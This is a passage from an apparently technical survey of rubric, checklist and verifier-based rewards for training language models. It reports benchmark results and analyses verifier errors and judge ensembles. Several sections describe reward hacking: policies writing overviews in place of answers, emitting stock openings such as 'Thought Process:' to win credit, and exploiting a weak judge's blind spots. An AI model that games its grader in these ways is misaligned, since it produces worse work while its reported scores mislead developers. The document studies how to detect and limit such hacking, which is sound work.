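Viswanathan and colleagues used the failure-based method to write checklists for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers to each instruction. The 72-billion-parameter model then scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every checklist item. It repeated this 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores to reduce noise.

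Language models are bad at checking things like whether a text contains the letter R three times, so when the large model was confident that code could settle an item exactly, it wrote a program to do so. The researchers averaged the program's score, either 0 or 100, with the judge's score. An answer's total was the average over all items, weighted by importance. The researchers kept the 40% of answer pairs that differed most on at least one item and trained the policy on them by *direct preference optimization*, which makes the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The checklist therefore only labeled a fixed set of answers. Training with GRPO would have been a harder test of the checklist, because the policy keeps producing new answers and can search for loopholes.

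Even so, some policies in early experiments exploited a loophole by writing a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself. For the landlord letter, that would be a paragraph explaining that the letter states the amount owed and sets a deadline. The researchers responded by adding one requirement to every checklist, with the maximum weight of 100. Under this requirement, the answer must directly address the request without excessive or off-topic material, and its tone must suit the context. This is close to a holistic judgment, and is neither atomic nor particularly objective. The researchers added it because the specific items had left too much out.

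The researchers compared the checklists with three holistic rewards. One used the same 72-billion-parameter judge, with nearly the same prompt and 25 scores per answer but no checklist, and the other two were the preference reward models Skywork and ArmoRM. Among the benchmarks, InFoBench measures the share of requirements that answers meet, and IFEval tests format rules that a program can check. The FollowBench column below shows how often an answer meets all its constraints. In Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, a model judge compares whole answers with those of a reference model.

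| Training signal | InFoBench | IFEval | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 78.1 | 77.3 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Judge without checklist | 76.1 | 75.2 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 83.5 | 76.0 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork | 82.0 | 76.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklists | 84.1 | 78.6 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

Training on the unaided judge's grades made the policy worse on all five benchmarks, while training on the same model's checklist scores improved all five. The difference on InFoBench was 8 points. The programs explain only part of the gain, since the policy trained on checklists without them scored 73.8 on FollowBench, 3.5 points above the one trained on the unaided judge's grades.

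One example suggests why the judge's grades were so poor without a checklist. For a request to translate a greeting into Spanish, the judge gave 100 both to a correct translation and to a jumble of several languages. With the checklist, it gave them 95 and 0. The program incorrectly passed the jumble as well as the correct translation, which is a reason to average its verdict with the judge's. Fixed criteria helped less than checklists. When the same judge rated every answer on instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty, the trained policy scored 80.0 on InFoBench and 74.6 on IFEval.

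The paper's title is too strong for the comparison with preference reward models. Checklists scored higher on the three benchmarks that count how many requirements an answer meets, though they beat ArmoRM by only 0.6 points on InFoBench. Skywork beat checklists narrowly on Arena-Hard and by 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, where ArmoRM also beat them. Correcting for answer length cut Skywork's AlpacaEval lead to 4.4 points, so length probably explains some of the lead but not all of it.

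A reward's agreement with human preferences did not predict how well it trained the policy. On RewardBench, which tests whether a scorer ranks the better of two answers first, checklist scores were 90.0% accurate on chat and 71.4% on safety, while ArmoRM was 96.9% and 90.5% accurate. Yet the policy trained with ArmoRM did worse than the one trained with checklist scores on four of the five benchmarks. A developer who picks a reward by its accuracy on such a test could therefore pick the wrong one. The checklists' lower accuracy on safety is still a good reason not to use them for safety training.

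The results were also less consistent when training started from the base version of the same model, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. After plain fine-tuning on WildChat answers, the model met all the constraints in FollowBench 55.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% after checklist training and 55.3% after checklist training without the programs. However, fine-tuning produced lower scores than checklists on IFEval and InFoBench, and it reduced the Arena-Hard score from 19.6 to 8.8, while checklist training left it at 19.4. Grading the answers for the checklist method took about 92 hours on eight H100 processors. Sampling five scores per item instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours, with similar results on IFEval and InFoBench but less consistent ones on FollowBench.

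### Rubrics against a grade from 1 to 10

*Rubrics as Rewards* tested criteria under GRPO. Gunjal and colleagues assembled about 20,000 medical prompts and 20,000 science prompts, most with reference answers. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, with an average of 7.5 criteria per prompt. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and used a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. In the main baseline, the same judge graded each answer without a rubric, on a Likert scale from 1 to 10.

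In the version published at the ICLR conference in 2026, Gunjal and colleagues report that the best rubric method achieved relative gains over this baseline of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science. In that method, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave a single grade from 1 to 10. This worked better than adding up separate verdicts, so the result supports telling a judge what to look for more than it supports splitting the judgment into parts. Using the same four general criteria for every prompt, such as being correct and concise, worked less well than writing a rubric for each prompt.

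A rubric can also give the judge knowledge. One medical prompt asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, and an essential criterion requires the answer to recommend about 150 mEq over the first four hours. A judge that reads this no longer needs to work out the dose. The rubric's author took it from the reference answer, so a fairer baseline is a judge that sees the reference answer and still gives one grade. Gunjal and colleagues included that baseline in a smaller experiment, training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others:

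| Training signal | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on expert answers | 20.4 |
| Grade from 1 to 10 | 23.9 |
| Grade from 1 to 10 with a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Generated rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9 |

The reference answer alone accounts for 7.8 of the 12 points between a plain grade and the best rubric, and turning it into criteria adds the other 4.2. The paper describes even the weakest rubric as significantly better than the grade with a reference, but the rubric scores 32.0 and the grade 31.7, which is practically a tie. A developer who has good reference answers can get most of the benefit without writing any criteria.

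A rubric helps more when the developer has no reference answers, raising the score from 23.9 to 32.0. Those rubrics came from o3-mini, a stronger model than the judge, but rubrics written by a 7-billion-parameter model raised the score almost as much, to 31.9. Explicit criteria therefore seem to help even when their author knows little. Without reference answers, rubrics from GPT-4o led to the highest score, 34.2.

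The physicians' rubrics did no better than the generated ones, even though physicians also wrote the criteria used in the test. The gap of 1.1 points is probably too small to show which is better, but the result suggests that experts can write or approve good answers and leave the rubrics to a model. Longer lists of criteria appeared to help. In a related experiment, rubrics with all their criteria scored 37.2, compared with 34.9 for the essential criteria alone.

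Gunjal and colleagues also varied the judge. They expected rubrics to help small judges most, and the improvement was largest with the smallest judge, which had 7 billion parameters. The policy trained with that judge scored 22.0% using plain grades and 26.7% using rubrics. The pattern was uneven across the other judges. Rubrics made no real difference with a 14-billion-parameter judge (25.0% versus 24.9% with plain grades), but they raised the score from 25.4% to 26.2% with a 32-billion-parameter judge and from 25.3% to 27.9% with GPT-4o-mini.

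### Stronger opponents and closer results

By 2026, researchers were comparing rubrics with better reward models. Jia and colleagues ran three training runs from the same starting policy on the same data and changed only the reward. Across five benchmarks, the policy trained with a preference reward model averaged 68.4. The policy trained by scoring each answer separately against a rubric averaged 69.4, and the one trained by comparing pairs of answers on each criterion averaged 71.3.

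Most of that gain comes from one benchmark, JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges writing. The pairwise rubric scored 54.4 on it and the reward model 43.8. On IFScale, which tests how many instructions a model can follow at once, the pairwise rubric led by 59.0 to 54.8. The reward model was slightly ahead on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, by 82.2 to 81.2. On short factual questions in Chinese, the reward model also beat the rubric that scored answers separately. The rubric judge had 235 billion parameters, so some of the rubric's overall advantage may come from the judge's size.

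Jia and colleagues removed this difference by comparing the rewards directly, without training a policy. They used Qwen3-8B as the rubric judge and compared it with a Skywork reward model built on Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million preference pairs. The rubric judge averaged 82.6% across four benchmarks and the reward model 77.6%. The judge had no extra training, though the researchers had refined its general principles on about 2,000 human preferences. The judge won by wide margins on RM-Bench, where the better answer may be shorter or plainer, and on JudgeBench, which tests judgment on hard reasoning. The reward model won by about three points each on RewardBench 2 and a set of human preferences from Chinese users. This suggests that rubrics are better at ignoring style and catching errors, while training on millions of comparisons still helps predict what people like.

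Criteria learned from comparisons may combine these strengths. Xu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy as Viswanathan and colleagues, also by direct preference optimization. When Rubric-ARM chose the better answer in each pair, the policy scored 47.1 on AlpacaEval and 57.8 on Arena-Hard, ahead of Skywork on both. After correction for length, its lead on AlpacaEval was only one point (42.5 to 41.5). With the earlier OpenRubrics models, the policy scored 47.0 on AlpacaEval, but it was level with Skywork after the correction and behind it on Arena-Hard. Xu and colleagues took the Skywork figures from earlier papers, so small differences in training or evaluation could account for a one-point lead. The results show that the large deficit on AlpacaEval came from the 2025 checklists, not from rubrics in general.

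It is also less certain now that each prompt needs its own rubric. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, trained a small model on HealthBench prompts with 13 general criteria drawn from the benchmark's own rubrics. They introduced the criteria one at a time and rewarded each answer for how often it beat the others on each criterion. The model's score rose by 14.6%, compared with 13.5% for training with rubrics written for each prompt. On a subset of HealthBench whose criteria several medical professionals had confirmed, the gains were 25.4% with the general criteria and 10.5% with the prompt-specific rubrics. The four generic criteria that failed in the earlier trial were vaguer and were introduced all at once, so they may have been a poor test of general rubrics.

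Motwani and colleagues' results in fiction show a risk of leaving a rubric unchanged. When they trained a model on a fixed rubric that scored each story separately, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against the starting model did not consistently improve. When they used their own method, three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the starting model's 70.5% of the time. That comparison shows that rubric training can improve stories, but not that it works better than training on a holistic reward.

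### What the benchmarks can show

HealthBench, InFoBench and FollowBench all score answers against lists of requirements, and IFEval uses programs to check requirements. Training on lists therefore prepares a policy for this kind of test. The gains are still real, because the test prompts are new and, in HealthBench, physicians wrote the criteria. But a quality missing from both the training and test lists can get worse without lowering the score. In the main experiments of *Rubrics as Rewards*, GPT-4o-mini was also the judge in both training and testing, so a policy could have raised its score by exploiting that model's mistakes. Policies trained on plain grades could have done the same, so this casts more doubt on the size of the improvements than on the ranking of the methods.

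AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have the opposite problem, because their judges share biases with preference reward models, including a bias toward longer answers. These judges compare whole answers without a list of criteria, so their verdicts can reflect qualities that no criterion mentions. GPQA-Diamond favors neither training method because its questions have fixed answers. The 7% gain there is therefore some of the best evidence that rubric training improves more than the ability to satisfy rubrics, though the benchmark covers only scientific knowledge and reasoning.

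The type of test can change which model does better. Motwani and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 judge their fiction model in two ways. The trained model's stories scored slightly lower than the starting model's on a rubric, at 40.0 against 40.8, but in direct comparisons Claude chose the trained model 59.2% of the time.

A fairer trial would train two copies of one policy on the same prompts, one with a rubric and one with a strong preference reward model. People who had not seen the criteria would compare the two models' answers. With 500 independent comparisons, the margin of error would be about 4.4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a 55% win rate from an even split. At Lambert's price for human preferences, the comparisons would cost at least $500, and more if the task needed physicians or lawyers.

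## Choosing verifiers and combining several of them

Every criterion needs a verifier, and the policy learns from the verifier's mistakes as readily as from its correct verdicts. A developer choosing a verifier has to know which mistakes it makes, whether the policy can learn to trigger them, and how much each verdict costs.

### Matching the verifier to the criterion

A program can count the words in the landlord letter. It can also check the amount owed, but something has to find that amount first, since the letter may also mention the monthly rent and a cleaning bill. Checking for insults requires a model judge because it depends on what the letter means.

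Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, built this division into a training system for questions about images. When a criterion checks for a specific value, such as a time or an option letter, a language model extracts that value from the response and a program compares it with the correct one. A model judge decides the other criteria. The extractor never receives the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of reporting what the response contains. Neither the extractor nor the judge receives the image, because either might work out the answer from it and credit a response that never gave that answer.

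A verifier makes a *false positive* when it credits an output that fails the criterion, and a *false negative* when it rejects an output that meets it. Yu and colleagues measured false positives on 1,000 deliberately faulty responses, some of which discussed the question at length but never chose a final answer. The full system's false-positive rate was 11.5%, compared with 15.1% without the program and 15.7% when the extractor could see the correct values. All three versions were about 95% accurate on ordinary responses, so testing only on those would not have revealed the difference.

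Programs that match answers to a reference mostly err by rejecting correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accept are correct. But the checkers reject 7% to 14% of correct answers on average, often because the notation differs, as with "0.5" and "1/2". On general science questions, they reject 42% to 65% of correct answers. Results also vary widely with settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of the same rewrites, all mathematically identical to the reference answer.

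Model judges mostly err by accepting too much. On a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, one language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones, while a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. Some judges even credit a response that contains only a colon or a stock opening phrase. But one reward model in the survey accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones. A program that tests a surface sign of quality can also accept far too much, as the search for "four hours" did in the headache question.

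Prices differ more than error rates. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million tokens read and $0.60 per million written, and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15. A training run with 12,500 prompts, 16 answers to each and five passes through the data produces a million answers. If the judge reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each answer, grading the run costs about $600 with the small model and $13,500 with the stronger one. Having people grade it would cost at least a million dollars at Lambert's price for human preferences.

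Those figures apply when the judge grades the whole rubric in one call instead of checking each criterion separately. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that separate calls changed judges' agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points, so using a single call saves compute with little effect on agreement.

| Verifier | Suited to | Cost per answer | Typical mistake |
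|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Counts, keywords, formats, exact answers | Practically nothing | Rejects a correct answer in an unexpected form |
| Extraction, then a program | Values stated somewhere in a longer text | One model call | Credits a value that the answer never gave |
| Model judge | Meaning, tone, quality of explanation | About $0.0006 to $0.0135 | Accepts an answer that is on topic but falls short |
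| Person | Measuring the errors of the others | A dollar or more | Gives inconsistent verdicts |

Having people grade every answer is too expensive, but a few hundred human grades can be used to estimate how often a cheaper verifier is wrong. If experts have marked 400 outputs as failing a criterion and the verifier accepts 10% of them, its false-acceptance rate is 10%, plus or minus about three percentage points. Some of the graded outputs should come from late in training, when the verifier may miss more errors. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of wrong answers that a verifier caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing the answers got stronger.

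### Why false positives do more harm

Under GRPO, a false positive and a false negative can change the adjusted rewards by equal amounts, but only the false positive trains the policy toward a wrong answer. Suppose the policy writes four wrong answers to a hard question and the verifier accepts one of them. That answer's adjusted reward is about +1.7 and the others get about −0.6, so training makes the accepted wrong answer more likely. If all four answers are right and the verifier rejects one, that answer gets about −1.7 and the others get about +0.6, so training moves the policy from one correct answer toward other correct answers.

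The harm is limited if errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether the output is right. If the false-positive rate is f and the false-negative rate is g, a wrong output earns f on average and a right one earns 1 − g. The difference between them is

J = 1 − f − g.

Since GRPO compares answers with their group's average, J measures how much of the learning signal remains. With f = 0.2 and g = 0.3, half of it remains. The policy learns more slowly when J is positive, learns nothing when J is zero, and learns to give wrong answers when J is negative. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of training questions, which makes J 0.2, and a 7-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on the competition problems, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%. Even when errors are random, false positives hurt performance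 somewhat more than false negatives. In a coding experiment, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With J fixed at 0.3, it scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives.

Errors that the policy can trigger at will are much worse. In a controlled experiment on arithmetic, researchers built a checker that gave false credit for the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. False credit for opening with "Certainly" limited accuracy to 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such damage, because using it earned too little reward. The same thing happens with real judges. When researchers trained a policy against a judge that credited stock openings, 94% of its outputs came to contain only the words "Thought Process:".

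A policy can also learn to avoid false negatives by writing correct answers in a form that the verifier accepts. In one case, it answered in Chinese because the checker rejected English. False negatives can still reduce accuracy, and repairing the naturally occurring ones in a mathematics checker raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. False positives can be fairly harmless if the policy cannot trigger them. Leaky coding tests inflated one model's training reward by 8 points but left its accuracy on new problems practically unchanged.

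### A weak and a strong verifier in the same training

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much the verifier matters by training the same 7-billion-parameter policy with two different verifiers, in medicine and in science, keeping the prompts, rubrics and settings the same. As a reference, they used a panel of three models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6), which graded outputs but never supplied a reward. Before training, they compared candidate verifiers' grades with the panel's majority verdict on 1,000 prompts per field. The weak verifier was GPT-4o-mini, also the judge in *Rubrics as Rewards*, and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model from OpenAI.

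| Verifier | Field | Agrees with panel | Wrongly credits | Wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Each row adds up to about 100%, so these are shares of all verdicts, not the rates f and g. The untrained policy met roughly 30% of the medical criteria. On that basis, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 15% of unmet criteria and wrongly rejected about 23% of met ones, which gives a J of about 0.6. If its errors had been random, they would only have slowed the policy's learning.

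The researchers measured what happened instead with an *exploitation rate*. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the training verifier now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then asked what share of these all three panel judges rejected, counting each criterion by its weight:

exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (weight of all newly credited criteria).

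If the verifier newly credits criteria with weights 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the panel unanimously rejects the one weighted 0.7, the rate is 0.7 / 2.0, or 35%. Requiring unanimity keeps the estimate low, because a criterion doesn't count as exploited if the panel disagrees about it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, the panel judged that the policy had not met most of the criteria it was newly getting credit for. With GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the rate under the weak medical verifier also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

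One weakness of this measure is that a borderline criterion whose verdict flips between checkpoints counts as newly credited each time it flips to yes. Once real improvement slows, such flips make up more of the total, so the rate can rise even if the policy has learned no new trick. Other evidence still suggests that the policy did get worse. In the weak medical run, the panel's score for the policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training reward kept rising. On HealthBench, the policy went from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and fell back to 27.7% by step 450, when the policy trained with the strong verifier was at 31.6%. The weak verifier improved the policy at first but stopped helping before the run was half over, and its own scores did not show this.

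Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern with a newer 8-billion-parameter policy, using GPT-4o-mini for the reward and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a check. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the policy's score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. Almost all of GPT-4o-mini's errors favored the policy, and it never wrongly rejected more than 3.1% of criteria.

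Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model write a one-sentence explanation of each of 53,447 wrong credits. They sorted the explanations into three types of failure. The examples below are invented answers to the headache question.

| Failure | Share | Criterion | What the verifier accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial satisfaction of a compound criterion | 36.0% | Gives the waiting time and the daily limit | "Wait at least four hours." |
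| Treating implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that many cold remedies contain paracetamol | "Be careful about taking other medicines." |
| Matching the topic and not the claim | 29.4% | Gives the limit of eight tablets in 24 hours | "Never take more than the recommended dose." |

The weak verifier gave about seven times as many wrong credits as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind of error were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The grading instructions already told both verifiers that every part of a criterion had to be satisfied, so a developer can do more about compound criteria by splitting them into atomic ones. The other two kinds of error call for wording that leaves less to infer, such as "contains the number eight and the period of 24 hours", which a program may be able to check.

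### A stopping signal that needs no verifier

The training reward could not show when to stop training, and a panel of strong judges costs money, though perhaps less than developers expect. At Claude Sonnet's prices and the token counts assumed above, three such judges would cost about $230 to grade 300 answers at each of 19 checkpoints. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no judge, which they call the *self-internalization gap*.

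The idea relies on the fact that a policy satisfies far more criteria when it can read them. The researchers put the rubric into the policy's instructions and generated ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then computed the probability that the same policy assigns to each of these answers with the rubric in its instructions, and again without it. The gap is the average, over all the answers, of

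(log-probability per token without the rubric) − (log-probability per token with the rubric).

If the two values for an answer are −0.9 and −0.6, its gap is −0.3. The average gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to answer without the rubric as it would with it.

In all four runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak verifiers, the gap stopped closing in the middle of training. The comparison works because the quality of the target answers stays roughly constant. In the weak medical run, answers written with the rubric in view scored between 0.75 and 0.83 with the panel throughout training, about twice as high as the policy's ordinary answers ever scored.

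Stopping training when the gap peaked had a modest benefit. Across three policy sizes, it lost at most 0.13% of panel reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping when the training reward peaked. Each configuration was trained only once. The gap compares the policy with its own reading of the rubric, so it cannot be used to detect damage to qualities the rubric omits. Mahmoud and colleagues found such damage even under the strong verifier.

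### What extra votes can and cannot fix

Another way to reduce false positives is to check the same criterion with several verifiers, called a *verifier ensemble*. Suppose three verifiers each accept 10% of bad outputs and reject 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent. A majority accepts a bad output when at least two verifiers are wrong, which happens with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. Requiring all three to accept lowers this to 0.1³, or 0.1%. But all three accept a good output with probability 0.9³, or 73%, so this stricter rule rejects 27% of good outputs.

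Now suppose that 5% of bad outputs fool all three verifiers, and that the rest of each verifier's 10% comes from independent errors.

| Rule | Bad outputs accepted, independent errors | Bad outputs accepted, 5% fool all three | Good outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 5.8% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.1% | 5.0% | 27.1% |

If all three verifiers are wrong about the same 5% of outputs, any voting rule that accepts their unanimous verdicts will be wrong at least 5% of the time. That figure applies only to the policy's current outputs. Training against a unanimous vote stops rewarding bad outputs that only one or two verifiers accept, but it still rewards those that all three accept, so these can become more common.

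Whether majority or unanimity is the better rule depends on the kind of error. If errors are independent and random, J is 0.94 for the majority, 0.80 for a single verifier and 0.73 for unanimity, so unanimity is worse than using one verifier. Unanimity makes sense when the main worry is that the policy will learn to exploit one verifier's weakness, and when the policy produces enough good outputs that training can still work after a quarter of them are rejected.

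A third rule is to accept an output when either of two verifiers accepts it, which suits rule-based checkers that reject too many correct answers. A system called TinyV sends only the rejected answers to a small language model. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer. The second verifier has to be strict, however. If the rule-based checker for the competition problems passed its rejections to the lenient language model described earlier, and their errors were independent, false negatives would fall from 10.4% to 1.7%. But false positives would rise from zero to 33.6%, and J would fall from 0.90 to 0.65. The TinyV study did not report how often its small model wrongly accepted an answer.

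### Judges that make the same mistakes

Independence is rare among language models. A standard formula converts a panel of n judges, whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent judges. At that correlation, even an infinite panel would be equivalent to only 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never agree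 on a wrong verdict.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Kohli also tried established methods for weighting the votes, but even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap to what independent judges would achieve. People disagree on many of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But the panel was equivalent to only two independent judges on RewardBench as well.

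Using judges from different companies doesn't make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on RewardBench. Each was over 90% accurate, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. In a wider set of six frontier models, errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as between judges from the same one. The errors of frontier models and small open models were much less correlated, at about 0.07. Adding five small judges to the six frontier ones raised the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8.

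More independent panels were not always more accurate. The mixed panel of eleven was right on 91.5% of the RewardBench pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone, because the small judges were much less accurate. On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%. The effective number measures how much an average of votes would vary by chance, so a developer has to measure accuracy separately.

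These correlations also affect how to read Mahmoud and colleagues' results, because their reference was a panel of three frontier models from different companies. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.56, the panel would be equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. The researchers compared the panel with expert verdicts on about 3,200 criteria in each field, using a score that averages accuracy on passes and failures. In medicine, the panel's unanimous rejections scored 80.5, GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Since the strong verifier was about as good as the panel, some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong verifier's run may have been correct. Panel errors are less likely to explain the large gap between the weak and strong runs, because GPT-4o-mini also scored lower against the experts' verdicts.

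### Weaver: weighing verifiers without an answer key

If verifiers differ in quality, they should not all get equal weight. Estimating their quality usually takes many labeled examples, but *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, a system that needs only a handful. In the main experiment, Llama 3.3 70B wrote 100 answers to each question in mathematics, science and general knowledge, and Weaver used 33 reward models and model judges to pick one.

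Weaver first puts the scores on a common scale, because reward models produce numbers in different ranges. From each score, it subtracts that verifier's lowest score, then divides the result by the difference between the verifier's highest and lowest scores. It then turns each score into a yes or no, using a threshold chosen using five to ten labeled questions. It also uses these questions to roughly estimate the share of answers that are correct.

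Next, Weaver discards verifiers that approve or reject almost every answer. If between 20% and 80% of answers are correct, it drops any verifier whose approval rate falls outside that range. A verifier that approves nearly everything adds little information and distorts later estimates. In a test of filtering rules, dropping these verifiers raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 85.2%.

The central step estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often it agrees with the others. Let p be the share of answers that are correct. If two verifiers' errors are independent, the covariance of their verdicts (how much more often they both say yes than chance would predict) is

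C₁₂ = p(1 − p) × J₁ × J₂,

where J₁ and J₂ are the same measure of signal as before. Two good verifiers agree often because both track the truth. With three verifiers there are three such equations and three unknowns. Suppose half the answers are correct, so that p(1 − p) is 0.25, and the observed covariances are C₁₂ = 0.12, C₁₃ = 0.08 and C₂₃ = 0.06. Dividing by 0.25 gives products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, and the only positive solution is J₁ = 0.8, J₂ = 0.6 and J₃ = 0.4. Reversing all three signs would fit equally well, so the method has to assume that most verifiers are better than chance. Weaver solves the equations for all the remaining verifiers at once, by searching for the values that best match the observed rates of agreement.

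The last step combines the votes. If each verifier in the example accepts half of all answers, the first accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, the second accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the third accepts 70% and 30%. If the first verifier accepts an answer and the other two reject it, the odds that the answer is correct are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.3 / 0.7), or 0.96, which is a probability of 49%. A majority vote would reject the answer, but the weighted vote gives it a nearly even chance of being correct. Weaver computes this probability for all 100 answers and picks the answer with the highest.

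| Method of choosing an answer | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Take the first answer | 68.4% |
| Take the most common answer | 72.2% |
| Average ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 87.7% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% |

Weaver scored 2.4 to 10.1 points higher than a plain average of the same verifiers, so its weights account for only part of its lead in the table. Running so many large models takes a lot of computation, so Saad-Falcon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model to predict Weaver's probabilities. On graduate-level science questions, the smaller model retained about 98% of Weaver's performance. They report that it reduced computation by 99.97%, but their totals for grading 100 answers, 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs, work out to a reduction of about 97%.

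Because the method assumes that verifiers make errors independently, it can mistake shared errors for accuracy. If the second and third verifiers in the example shared a blind spot that raised C₂₃ from 0.06 to 0.12, the estimates would become 0.57, 0.85 and 0.57. The second verifier would then appear to be the best, and the one that is actually best would lose much of its influence. Filtering reduces this risk but does not remove it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains from extra verifiers to biases that the verifiers share on hard questions.

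Weaver's results also come from choosing among 100 answers generated by a fixed policy, on questions that have known solutions. Using its scores as a reward would be a harder test, because a policy in training would have many thousands of attempts to find an answer that the ensemble, or the small model that imitates it, scores wrongly.

### Ensembles as training rewards

The earliest tests of ensembles under that kind of pressure used preference reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues trained several reward models and compared three ways of combining their scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They used a larger reward model's scores as a proxy for true quality. When they selected the best of up to 12,500 answers, the lowest score and the penalized average showed no over-optimization,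 while the plain average did when a quarter of the preference labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, the same two rules reduced over-optimization, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for drift from the starting model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles beat single reward models, and that they worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles did not prevent some forms of reward hacking, because all the members made similar errors. These shared errors are the 5% floor in the example above, and the work on judge panels three years later found the same problem in much stronger models.

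Disagreement among members is also a poor guide to where an ensemble is wrong. Penalizing disagreement cannot catch an error that every member makes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) also cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which using disagreement to choose new comparisons to collect worked no better than choosing them at random.

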